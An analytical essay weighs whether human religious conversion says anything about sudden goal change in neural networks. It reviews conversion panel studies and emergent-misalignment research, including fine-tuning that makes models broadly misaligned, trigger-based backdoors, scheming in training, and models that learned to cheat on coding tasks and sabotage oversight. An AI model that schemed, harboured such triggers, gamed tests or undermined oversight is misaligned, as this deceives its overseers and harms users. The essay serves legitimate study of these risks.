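# Human conversion and sudden goal change in neural networks: where the comparison breaks down

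## What is being compared, and why would anyone compare it?

In a conversion, a person adopts a new religion or cause and reorders their goals, practices and identity around it. The best-known case is Paul of Tarsus. In the New Testament account, he was hunting down followers of Jesus when a vision on the road to Damascus stopped him, and he spent the rest of his life as a missionary for the faith he had persecuted.

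A case from machine learning looks similar. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten ways to get money quickly. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money, whereas the original model's began with freelance work.

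In both stories, a broad change followed something narrow. Nearly everything Paul did changed after one episode on a road, and the model's answers to unrelated questions changed after some 6,000 wrong answers about cars. Researchers call the effect in models emergent misalignment, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven. Neither story, as told, explains why the change spread so far.

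Some writers on AI take the comparison further and ask whether a network could go, over a short stretch of training, from having no overall goal to having one that governs most of what it does. People occasionally seem to change in this way. The dispute is over whether such changes in people are evidence about networks.

Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to hold an extreme political or religious commitment, with or without violence. A person can convert without radicalizing, as someone who becomes a Quaker usually does. A lifelong party member who drifts to the extreme of his party's creed may have radicalized without converting to anything. Goal reorganization is a change in what a system pursues across many situations, as opposed to a change in one habit or skill. Entering a monastery reorganizes a person's goals, while giving up meat for Lent changes only a habit. The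 term is meant to apply equally to people and machines.

### How developers make a language model

A neural network takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them in a long series of steps, and outputs new numbers. These steps use the network's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network responds. In a language model, the input is text converted to numbers, and the output is a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next.

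Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. A training program shows the network a passage and checks how much probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose the passage is "the capital of France is" and the network gave "Paris" two percent. For each weight, the program calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have given "Paris" more probability, then moves the weight a tiny distance in that direction. This update to all the weights is one gradient step, and a training run consists of a great many of them on different text. Anyone who claims that a network changed suddenly has to account for the fact that a single step usually does very little.

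Developers do this in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the network learns to predict large amounts of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this produces so much ability. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a network needs some method for multiplying. To continue a story in which David gives his ex-colleague Linda a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job, it needs some model of what David and Linda each want. A pre-trained network can therefore produce many personas in text, where a persona is a character with traits and apparent aims.

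A pre-trained model will already continue a transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", writing the Assistant's lines much as it would write David's. Post-training is further training that adjusts the model's weights to make those lines more helpful and less harmful. From here on, "the Assistant" means the persona that post-training makes a chat model's default.

Developers do this mainly with two methods. In fine-tuning, they continue training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and the gradient steps raise the probability of the example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and the steps make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers also train for character directly. *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from the RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training, traces this practice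 to Claude 3 in 2024, the first model that the company Anthropic trained with a stage meant to produce traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

The car-advice experiment used fine-tuning and produced a persona shift, a broad change in the character a model displays. Either training or the conversation can cause such a shift. When a user asks a model to talk like a pirate, the text it is reading changes its behaviour but not its weights. This is called in-context influence, and its effect doesn't carry over to a new conversation. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the resulting shift appears in every new conversation until further training removes it.

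Researchers can also save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one point in training, and test it later. Wang and colleagues did this in their reinforcement-learning runs and found that misalignment rose as training went on. Researchers who study human conversion have no equivalent and must rely mostly on what converts remember.

In the machine case, it is unclear who the convert would be. Marks and colleagues think it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network itself, but sensible to attribute them to the characters it produces, just as one can discuss what David wants. On their account, post-training selects and refines a persona, so the car-advice result is a change of character, roughly as in a novel. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *The persona selection model*, leaves open whether post-training also gives the system goals of its own beyond those of any persona. Someone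 who fears a machine conversion may have in mind a new character or a new goal in the network that produces the characters, and evidence of a new character is not necessarily evidence of a new goal in the network.

### The worry about consolidation

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who writes scenarios about advanced AI, illustrates the starting point in *AI Goals Forecast* (2025) with a person who has two social circles, an activist group and a group of colleagues. The person fully pursues each circle's aims when among its members and never notices that the two could help or obstruct each other. Kokotajlo calls the machine version an if-else compromise, in which a system pursues one goal in some contexts and another goal elsewhere. He and two other forecasters each gave an 80 or 90 percent chance that such compromises would feature prominently in the goals of the future system they were imagining.

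The worry is that training could merge such a bundle into one long-range goal. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls this process value systematization. In his essay of the same name, an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start from ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare. For a machine, he imagines curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources merging into the pursuit of power over the world. He adds that the process can also turn out well, since obedience and human morality might merge into doing what people would have wanted on reflection.

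If a model's goals changed slowly, people testing successive checkpoints would have a fair chance of seeing it happen. If the change came between one test and the next, the earlier test would find nothing, and the later one might also find nothing because the model now had a goal and a reason to hide it. Scheming means behaving well in training in order to keep or gain the power to pursue a different goal later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that a very wide variety of goals could motivate scheming, provided that performing well in training is a good way to get power. He put the probability of scheming at 25 percent if developers use baseline methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme. That was his personal estimate in 2023, and it covers scheming that arises by any route, including gradual ones.

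Ngo also suggests that a model might systematize its values only after it encounters situations unlike any in its training, as a politician might think seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. Tests during training would miss this change.

The same literature also gives good reasons to doubt that a network's goals change suddenly, so that claim needs its own support. The idea that a goal can be swapped or installed fits a system that stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it. In *The goal guarding hypothesis*, Carlsmith contrasts this arrangement with a messier one, in which goals blur into the tastes, impulses and patterns of attention that also make up the system's abilities. Ngo points out that gradient steps are local, so a network's values should by default change slowly. He also expects that AI systems may systematize their values much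 less than people do, and notes that even people systematize their morals but hardly ever their taste in food. Kokotajlo's account of how a model moves from playing a role to scheming is also mostly gradual, with useful sub-goals hardening over a long course of training.

A model would not necessarily be safe if consolidation never happened. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the objection that an advanced system might remain a set of competing habits, each active in its own context, and replies that the habits training selects for their usefulness may include seeking power. Whether consolidation happens therefore mainly affects how unified a model's aims could become and how much warning anyone would get.

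Kokotajlo lists three ways to think about powerful future AI systems: through formal theories of rational agents, through the weaker AI systems that already exist, and through the capable general agents that already exist, which are humans and their organizations. Humans do change their goals. He mentions people who study philosophy and come out with grand ambitions, and people who quietly stop believing in a cause and may or may not keep up appearances. *Will AI be able to rethink its goals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also cites revolutionaries who override the fear of death and religious ascetics. These examples show that at least one kind of intelligent system can reorganize its goals, but not whether a system that learns by gradient steps would do so, or would do so suddenly.

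### When a likeness counts as evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of the argument. A familiar case (the source) resembles a less familiar one (the target) in known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. Here the source is human conversion, the target is a network in training, and the further feature is a sudden reorganization of goals.

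In a 1966 book, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy as a table with one column for each case. Each row shows whether the two cases match on a feature, and each column shows how the features of one case are related, especially which cause which. She used terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, the negative analogy of the known differences, and the neutral analogy of features of the source that may or may not have a match in the target. For Paul and GPT-4o, the positive analogy includes a narrow cause with a broad effect. The negative analogy includes Paul's body and his past among other people, which GPT-4o lacked. The main open question, whether a network can acquire a single governing goal in a short time, belongs to the neutral analogy.

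Subtracting the number of differences from the number of likenesses does not measure the strength of an analogy, because many likenesses are irrelevant. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued for life on other planets on the grounds that they orbit the sun as the earth does, turn on their axes, and in several cases have moons. Most of these likenesses have no known part in producing life on earth, so adding more of the same kind would not have strengthened his argument.

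According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people commonly reason about circuits by picturing electric current as water in a pipe. The pressure difference across a pipe equals the rate of flow times a constant, just as the voltage difference across a wire equals the current times the resistance. Someone who knows that doubling the pressure doubles the flow can therefore correctly infer that doubling the voltage doubles the current. The inference works even though wires carry no water, because in both cases the flow depends on a push against resistance.

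Hesse therefore required that the features within the source be causally connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges this a little too strict, since Benjamin Franklin used twelve likenesses between lightning and laboratory electricity to predict correctly that pointed rods would attract lightning, although no known cause connected those likenesses to the attraction. The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two looser conditions. The shared features must have a clear causal, statistical or mathematical connection to the outcome in the source, and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it. For conversion, the working rule is that the likeness supports the inference only if the features that people and networks share are the ones that produced the reorganization in people.

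An argument can meet Bartha's conditions and still prove rather little. Some analogies show only that an idea deserves investigation, while others make it more probable. Darwin claimed only a very slight probability from his analogy between selective breeding and natural selection, and rested his case on the facts that natural selection could explain. A comparison between Paul and a language model could easily show that an idea deserves investigation but would hardly make it more probable.

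Judging the comparison therefore requires knowing what produces the change in a conversion. The light on the road is the most memorable thing in Paul's story, but it may or may not have been what reorganized his life. Other candidates are the group that takes a convert in, the story the convert learns to tell about the past, the new identity, and the convert's own efforts. A congregation looks nothing like a gradient step, but that difference counts against the analogy only if the congregation has an effect in a conversion that no part of training has. For each feature, then, we need to find out what it does in a conversion and whether anything in training has the same effect.

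## What changes when a person converts, and how fast?

The psychologist William James gave the classic account of conversion in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). He wrote that a divided and unhappy self becomes unified and happy, either suddenly or gradually. Religious ideas move from the edge of the person's mind to the centre, and religious aims take up most of the person's energy. This process is close to the value systematization that Ngo imagines in a network.

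Later writers mostly kept the idea that conversion is a drastic change. In *Spiritual Conversion*, Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) reviewed nearly a century of research and found that most researchers included radical change in their definition. By that definition, a person who joins a church and changes little hasn't converted, so every conversion is dramatic. It is more useful to ask how much people change when they take up a religion.

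Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) argued in *Religious Conversion and Personality Change* that conversion affects some levels of personality more than others. It seems to have very little effect on the most basic level, which consists of temperament and the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and emotional stability). But it can profoundly change the middle level, which contains goals, feelings, attitudes and behaviour, and the third, which contains identity and the meaning a person finds in life. So a shy and punctual man who becomes a Baptist will probably stay shy and punctual, but he may stop drinking, give away a tenth of his income and think of himself as a different person.

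Goal reorganization belongs to the middle level, so this scheme allows for it. Paloutzian and colleagues saw the same pattern in sudden and gradual conversions, which suggests that a large change doesn't have to be fast. They also warned that most of the research was retrospective, relying on converts' memories of their former selves, and cross-sectional, comparing different people at a single time.

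### Studies that began before the conversion

A prospective study measures people before the event of interest, so it doesn't depend on their later memory. Nobody knows in advance who will convert, so researchers have to survey many people repeatedly over several years. The repeated surveys are roughly the human equivalent of a series of training checkpoints.

*Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2023) used 11 waves of surveys from a nationally representative sample of about 20,000 Dutch adults, of whom 181 converted to Christianity and 450 left it. The converts attended more services and prayed more as their conversion approached, but their belief in God did not rise. Around the time of conversion they became slightly less emotionally stable, less extraverted and less agreeable, which the researchers had not expected.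 Their well-being did not change.

In Paul's story, he first comes to believe and then changes his behaviour. But the Dutch converts, on average, were already behaving more like believers before they called themselves Christians. Some may have joined in before they believed, while others may have believed in God for years before they started going to church.

A smooth average can hide sharp individual changes, though. Suppose ten people each go overnight from never attending church to attending every week. One does so a month before calling himself a Christian, another four months before, another a year before. Their average attendance rises gradually. The Dutch result is therefore good evidence about the order of events but weaker evidence about how quickly any one person changed.

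Hui, Cheung and colleagues, in *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, measured something closer to goals. They followed 455 non-Christians, recruited mainly in Hong Kong and Macau, for three years. By the end, 46 described themselves as Christians, 44 of whom had started with no religion. The researchers compared these converts with 92 people who had been Christians throughout and 92 who had stayed non-Christian, matching the groups on gender, age, education and income.

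The converts differed from the other groups in how their values changed, but not in how their Big Five traits changed. Values here are broad goals that guide a person across situations, such as achievement, security or benevolence, so a change in values is the closest thing in these studies to goal reorganization. The converts came to care more about tradition and benevolence, and ended up closer to the long-standing Christians on both. Their concern for achievement fell more than it did in either comparison group. They also came to care less about conformity, although Christians usually care about it more than other people do. Hui and colleagues suspect that becoming a Christian in a very secular society takes some willingness to defy the people around you. Anxiety and stress also fell more sharply among the converts.

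These shifts were modest. Once the researchers had removed the effects of the other factors in the comparison, the groups' different rates of change explained roughly 4 to 6 percent of the remaining variation in each value and 7 percent in stress. The tradition result, the largest among the values, also rests on a poor scale. Answers to its questions were so weakly correlated (a reliability of 0.35, where 1 is perfect) that the questions may not have measured a single thing. The benevolence scale was much more reliable, at 0.83.

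Hui and colleagues also checked whether a few people had changed far more than the averages showed. They counted people who had moved by at least half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) on a trait or on a general belief about how the world works. These people were no more common among converts than among non-converts. The count did not cover values, where a few extreme cases would matter most for the comparison with networks.

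The belief that there is only one true religion was the only factor measured at the start of the study that predicted who would convert, and it raised the odds about nineteenfold. Traits, values, psychological symptoms and having religious friends did not predict conversion. Someone who thinks only one religion is true has less to change to become a Christian than someone who thinks all religions are partly true. The researchers recruited partly through churches, so some future converts may already have been moving toward conversion when the researchers first measured them.

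*Religion and the Development of Character* (Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues, 2020), which followed a New Zealand national panel over nine years, did find that traits changed. According to Patheos, a website about religion, converts' personalities did not change before conversion, but afterwards they scored higher on honesty and humility, conscientiousness, and neuroticism. Patheos describes all 31,604 participants as converts or deconverts, but that is more likely the size of the whole panel. It also treats how much they changed as an open question.

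No trait changed in the same direction in all three places. Emotional stability fell in the Netherlands and neuroticism, its opposite, rose in New Zealand, but the Hong Kong converts became less anxious and showed no distinctive change in emotional stability. Conscientiousness rose only in New Zealand. If conversion had a large and general effect on basic traits, at least one trait would probably have changed in the same direction in all three places.

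Belief and personality can also change gradually together without a conversion. In *Religiosity Change and its Effects on Personality*, Lenhausen analysed 11 years of data on more than 12,000 Dutch people. When people became more agreeable than usual for them, they tended afterwards to believe in God more strongly than usual, and stronger belief also tended to precede greater agreeableness.

### Why converts remember a bigger change

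Studies based on memory report much more dramatic changes. Zinnbauer and Pargament questioned 130 Christian students at an American university. In the previous two years, 40 of them had had a conversion experience, 40 had become more religious without one, and 50 had not changed religiously. The students described themselves as they were now and as they remembered being six months before the change (or, if they hadn't changed, six months before the study). The table gives their average scores on a test of self-esteem, self-confidence, self-reliance and sense of identity, on which a lower score is better.

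| Group | Remembered score | Current score |
|---|---|---|
| Converts | 58.1 | 43.5 |
| Became more religious without converting | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| No religious change | 50.0 | 46.1 |

The converts remembered their personalities improving by more than one standard deviation, which is a very large change for a couple of years. But the students who had become more religious without converting remembered almost exactly as much improvement. The two groups also reported similar growth in spirituality and similar stress beforehand. So even in the students' own recollection, a conversion experience added very little to the effect of gradual religious change.

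Hui and colleagues describe an even clearer contrast between two studies. In 2011, Halama and Lačná asked converts and their close acquaintances to rate the converts' current personalities and, from memory, their personalities before conversion. The ratings showed gains in emotional stability, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Bleidorn and colleagues, who did not rely on memory, found small declines in the first three. Asking acquaintances only partly guards against biased recall, since they were also remembering and presumably knew about the conversion.

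Retrospective studies might overstate change for several reasons. Converts rate their past and present selves on the same day, already knowing that a conversion came between them. The "before" rating is therefore partly a judgement about how much the conversion mattered. Converts also learn to tell their lives as a story of being lost and then found, which gives them a reason to remember the earlier self as worse. Finally, researchers who look for people with a conversion experience will miss those whose change was too undramatic for them to call it a conversion.

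Comparison groups also matter. In Hong Kong and Macau, depressive mood fell over the three years among converts, Christians and non-Christians alike. A convert looking back could honestly report feeling better and credit the conversion with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

Converts' memories of distress before conversion still have some value, because converts may be exaggerating a real difference. Zinnbauer and Pargament cite a study by Ullman in which 80 percent of converts remembered serious distress in the two years before conversion. In the study by Hui and colleagues, future converts were somewhat more anxious than the non-believers at the outset, although the two groups did not differ in overall symptoms or major life events.

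### How quickly it happens

None of these studies can date a change to within days. Hui and colleagues measured values only at the beginning and the end, so a convert whose values changed in one night would have produced the same two scores as one whose values changed over three years.

There is fairly good evidence that a sudden shock can set off religious conversions. On 22 February 2011, an earthquake struck Christchurch and killed 185 people. *Faith after an Earthquake* (Sibley and Bulbulia, 2012) compares surveys of the same New Zealanders from 2009 and 2011. In the region around Christchurch, 8.6 percent of respondents had gone from no religion to a religion, against 5.3 percent in the rest of the country. If the region would otherwise have matched the rest, about three people in every hundred took up a religion because of the disaster, and most of the region's converts would have converted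 without it. But the surveys were two years apart and aftershocks continued for many months, so the converts could have changed that same night or slowly over the months that followed.

Schnitker, Barrett and Emmons (2014), in *Longitudinal Study of Religious and Spiritual Transformation in Adolescents*, tested teenagers before a religious summer camp and again a year later. Immediately after the camp, they also asked the teenagers whether they had undergone a religious transformation there. The third who said they had improved more than the others in psychological well-being and in qualities such as patience and gratitude. However, the reported transformation did not predict any gain in their sense of meaning, which belongs to the level of personality that conversion is supposed to change profoundly. Taking part in the activities of the organization that ran the camp did predict such a gain.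 Many of the teenagers may also have been renewing a faith they already held.

The only figures on the scale of days come from a 1981 study by Paloutzian, which Schnitker and colleagues summarize. People who had converted within the past week reported a very strong sense of purpose in life. Those who had converted a month earlier reported no more purpose than non-converts, and those who had converted six months earlier reported a moderately high level. Each group contained different people, so the dip could reflect differences between the groups. But if the dip is real, anyone who tested converts in the first week would badly overestimate how much of the change was already stable.

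The evidence for slow change is stronger when people leave a religion. In Bleidorn and colleagues' study, deconverts' belief and practice declined before, during and after their departure. Chen and Streib, in *Characteristics, predictors and outcomes of religious deconversion*, followed 502 people in Germany and the United States, some of whom left the religion they had grown up in. Those who left had been less religious than those who stayed at a measurement taken, on average, eight years earlier. Petrova (2025), in *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion*, reports that people who leave also tend to become more politically liberal. Gradual deconversion does not prove that conversion is gradual too, and The Psychologist quotes researchers on faith exit who warn against treating leaving as conversion in reverse.

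### How far to trust the undramatic picture

Nearly all of these converts became Christians, and the samples were small. Forty-six people are too few to detect a small change reliably, so some traits that appeared unchanged may have changed slightly. These panels include no conversions to political causes, which might more closely resemble a machine's adoption of a new goal.

The bigger problem is that the panel studies mostly count someone as a convert when their answer to a question about religious affiliation changes. McDonald found in New Zealand data that 15 percent of people who had said they had no religion named one three years later, and that choosing "No Religion" does not mean having no religious beliefs. These people can't all have had an experience like Paul's. Many of them must have changed little, so the average understates how much some converts changed.

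In a 1972 study of new Mormons, Seggar and Kunz concluded that conversion was a slow growth of identification with the church. Zinnbauer and Pargament objected, fairly, that joining a group is not the same as converting. Their own study avoided this problem by selecting students with a conversion experience and excluding anyone who had changed denomination, but it still found little that strongly distinguished the converts from people who had become more religious gradually.

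In the popular picture, conversion involves both a moment of decision and a reorganization of the person's goals. The decision may well be sudden, and converts can often name the day. The evidence suggests that the reorganization is usually spread out around that moment, with some behaviour changing beforehand, and that it leaves most of the personality alone. James's *The Varieties of Religious Experience* distinguishes two types of conversion, and *Defining Transformative Experiences*, a review of research on life-changing experiences, quotes his view that the volitional type is usually gradual.

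Some converts may nonetheless change their whole lives suddenly. Hui and colleagues quote a later review in which Paloutzian calls complete transformations of life, belief and behaviour "statistically rare", and these studies could easily have missed them. If one conversion in a hundred were like Paul's, a sample of 46 converts would have only about a 37 percent chance of including one. A sample of 181 would probably include one or two, but they would barely affect the average.

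## What changes when a model's character shifts?

In people, conversion seems to change goals and identity over months or years while leaving temperament mostly alone. The closest candidate for a machine equivalent is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as the bad car advice used on GPT-4o, makes it misbehave more broadly. Researchers can compare checkpoints from before and after the change to look for what changed inside the network.

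Jan Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the fine-tuning data.

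Betley's group also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests to give a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second control is more informative because its answers were identical to the harmful ones, so the insecure code alone can't explain the change.

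*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the experiment on four models with the original secure and insecure datasets. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better alignment.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
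| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Every model scored much lower after training on insecure code. Qwen3 also scored eleven points lower after training on secure code, so fine-tuning on code of any kind probably caused part of its drop after insecure code.

An average score doesn't show how often a model gives bad answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four smaller models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and counted the answers that were both coherent and misaligned. These made up 17 to 35 percent of the total, depending on the model and the subject. After fine-tuning on good advice about the same subjects, the figure never exceeded 0.42 percent. The harmful advice caused the difference, but even in the worst case about two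 answers in three did not count as misaligned.

### The toxic persona

As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Wang and colleagues analysed GPT-4o's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a stock of 2.1 million. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, and many features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as sarcasm. The autoencoder learned its features from pre-training text, so the features it found in the fine-tuned models had probably formed before GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice.

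The procedure had four steps:

1. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 44 questions and calculated how much the average activity of each feature had changed.
2. They picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen.
3. They added each of these to the original model's activations, a technique called steering, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making the answers incoherent. They also subtracted these ten from the misaligned models.
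4. They read the passages that activated each of the ten most strongly.

Wang and colleagues named the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and was also active on prompts that give a model a character to play in order to get round its rules. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, without changing any weights. Subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. The change in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison.

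This is better causal evidence than anyone has for a human conversion. A psychologist can study whether future converts were more anxious than other people, but can't lower that anxiety to see whether they still convert.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. In one, Gemma 3, adding a single feature to a well-behaved version made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, far more than fine-tuning had. They also steered three of the models with features picked at random from those whose activity had changed most. This almost never produced coherent misalignment, so the effect does not come from just any disturbance to the network.

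Their results also suggest that a single evil character is too simple an explanation. In Gemma 2, three features each produced a different kind of misbehaviour: megalomania, rules about how men and women should behave, and calls to mass action. Several of Wang and colleagues' ten features concerned sarcasm, and one was most active on long satirical passages of bad advice.

Chen and colleagues (2025) found a simpler way to locate a trait in a network. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their method starts from a plain description of the trait, such as "evil". It collects activations from text that shows the trait and from text that doesn't, then subtracts the second average from the first to get a persona vector. Researchers can monitor the trait by measuring how far a model's activations lie along this vector, or suppress it by subtracting some of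 the vector from the activations while the model runs.

Marks and colleagues highlight Chen's finding that training data, a written instruction and examples in a conversation can all move a model along the same vectors. Fine-tuning and in-context influence thus seem to share some mechanisms, even though only fine-tuning changes the weights. A model that turns nasty after training may be doing much the same thing as one that a user has asked to play a villain.

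### Training as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues explain these results with a rule they call the persona selection model. They expect each training example to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give the example's answer to its question. One version treats the network as if it held a set of guesses about who is speaking. Each example then gives more weight to the guesses that made the answer likely and less to the others.

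Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the Assistant is careful rather than malicious. A developer then trains it on an answer that tells a user with chest pain to sleep it off. A careful adviser would give an answer that bad by mistake 2 percent of the time, and a malicious one would give it 20 percent of the time. Since the malicious character is ten times as likely to give the answer, the odds become 999 to 10, and the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. A second bad answer raises it to 9 percent, a third to 50 percent and a fourth to 91 percent.

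Suppose a user asks this model how to make money quickly. If the malicious character proposes a crime in 30 percent of its answers and the careful one never does, then after three bad medical answers the model will propose a crime about 15 percent of the time, even though no training example mentioned money. Real training would change the model much more slowly, since a gradient step moves the weights much less than a full update of this kind, but the example shows how narrow training could have a broad effect.

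The same arithmetic explains the teaching control. If a user asks for insecure code to show a class, a careful assistant is about as likely to supply it as a malicious one, so the answer barely changes the odds that the assistant is malicious. Developers use this in inoculation prompting, rewriting training requests so that an unwanted answer looks acceptable.

Persona selection also fits a detail in Wang and colleagues' results. They trained some models on cartoonishly wrong advice and others on subtly wrong advice. The models trained on cartoonish advice, the kind a satirist writes, gave more satirical or absurd answers and showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction. The subtle advice caused slightly more misalignment, as one would expect if it is stronger evidence of a writer who means harm.

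The loss of safety training can't fully explain why fine-tuning makes a model broadly misaligned, because a model that never had safety training reacts in the same way. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on bad advice. Before the fine-tuning it misbehaved only in a few narrow areas, but afterwards it was broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary version after fine-tuning.

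Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A defender of persona selection can reasonably reply that a story about a villain isn't evidence of what the Assistant is like. But the model-written phrasing may also have mattered, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

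### Is it a single character?

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) refines the persona account by distinguishing "character", a lasting disposition that training creates, from "persona", which is what a model displays in a particular conversation. Character is a latent variable because nobody observes it directly, but it affects many things that people do observe.

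Su and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on health, career and car questions, with answers that were either written as an evil character or merely incorrect. The evil answers caused much more misalignment but hardly affected scores on a general knowledge test. The incorrect answers lowered those scores but caused almost no misalignment. They conclude that emergent misalignment reflects a change of disposition rather than corrupted knowledge.

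The comparison favours their view by design, since answers written to be evil display the trait the tests measure. The near-zero result for incorrect advice also conflicts with the results of Vetter and colleagues, who found misalignment in 23 to 27 percent of answers from one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B, after training on harmful advice. The two groups used different data and scoring, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is real.

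The distinction between character and persona is still useful, because a disposition can remain in the weights without showing in the model's behavior. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger, such as a rare word, and 500 good answers to the same prompts without the trigger. The models then behaved almost normally until the trigger appeared.

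Dubiński and colleagues got a similar result without planting a trigger, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the prompt also told it to fill in a code template, the rate was 25 percent. They suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", characters that appear only in certain contexts.

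Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) go further in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* and deny that the change is a general switch of character. For each of several hundred test questions, they measured the distance between the original model's activations on that question and its average activations on the training prompts. Questions closer to that average tended to draw more evil answers after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation.

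When Li and colleagues instead told models to act evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08, as one would expect if the models were playing a villain who is equally bad everywhere. But that average combines opposite results from different models. The correlation was −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as with fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma. A conditional persona would also produce a fading effect, since the character would appear less often as the context grew less like the training data. Li and colleagues' evidence is therefore strong against a wholesale switch but weaker against persona accounts in general.

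Their experiments with format support the same conclusion. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, cut misalignment by about half on average without changing the content. It would be surprising if a person's religious conversion depended this much on the format of the sermon.

Costa and Vicente raise a different possibility, that fine-tuning damages the network's ability to keep characters distinct. They had four models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people, and asked each question ten times. GPT-4o gave the highest or lowest possible rating 19 percent of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 73 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48 percent after fine-tuning on secure code. The models' answers also became less stable when the same "person" was asked the same question again. A measure of this stability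 fell by an average of 75 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60 percent after secure code.

The researchers call this loss of stability persona-model collapse and think it can happen alongside a shift towards a darker character. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge showed no detectable fall, so they hadn't simply become less capable. However, most of the loss also appeared after harmless training. Training on insecure code did cause an extra loss, but a smaller one than the headline figure suggests. This loss also fits poorly with the comparison to conversion, since a convert ought, if anything, to give more settled answers to moral questions.

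### Has a goal changed?

Goal reorganization would have to show up across many situations, but these experiments mostly record what a model writes in a single reply. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. That is a reasonable test of character but a weak test of goals, because a model can recommend robbing a bank without trying to rob one.

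A better test would give the model a long task with several possible routes, then check whether it kept pursuing the same goal nobody had requested, even when that made the task harder. Wang and colleagues' paper comes closest to this in a preliminary study of models that learned to cheat on real coding problems. These models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, yet scored zero on the usual misalignment questions, so those questions can miss important changes in behaviour. But increased deception is not evidence of a single goal either, since a model might deceive for different reasons in different tasks.

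So far, the experiments show a change in the character a model displays. The change appears in a minority of its answers, and more in some contexts than in others. The experiments give little reason to think that a single new goal now controls the model's behavior.

### Where agency might lie

A change of character could still be a change of goal if the character is what has goals. Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future and acting to satisfy them. They describe several views of where agency lies in a chat model.

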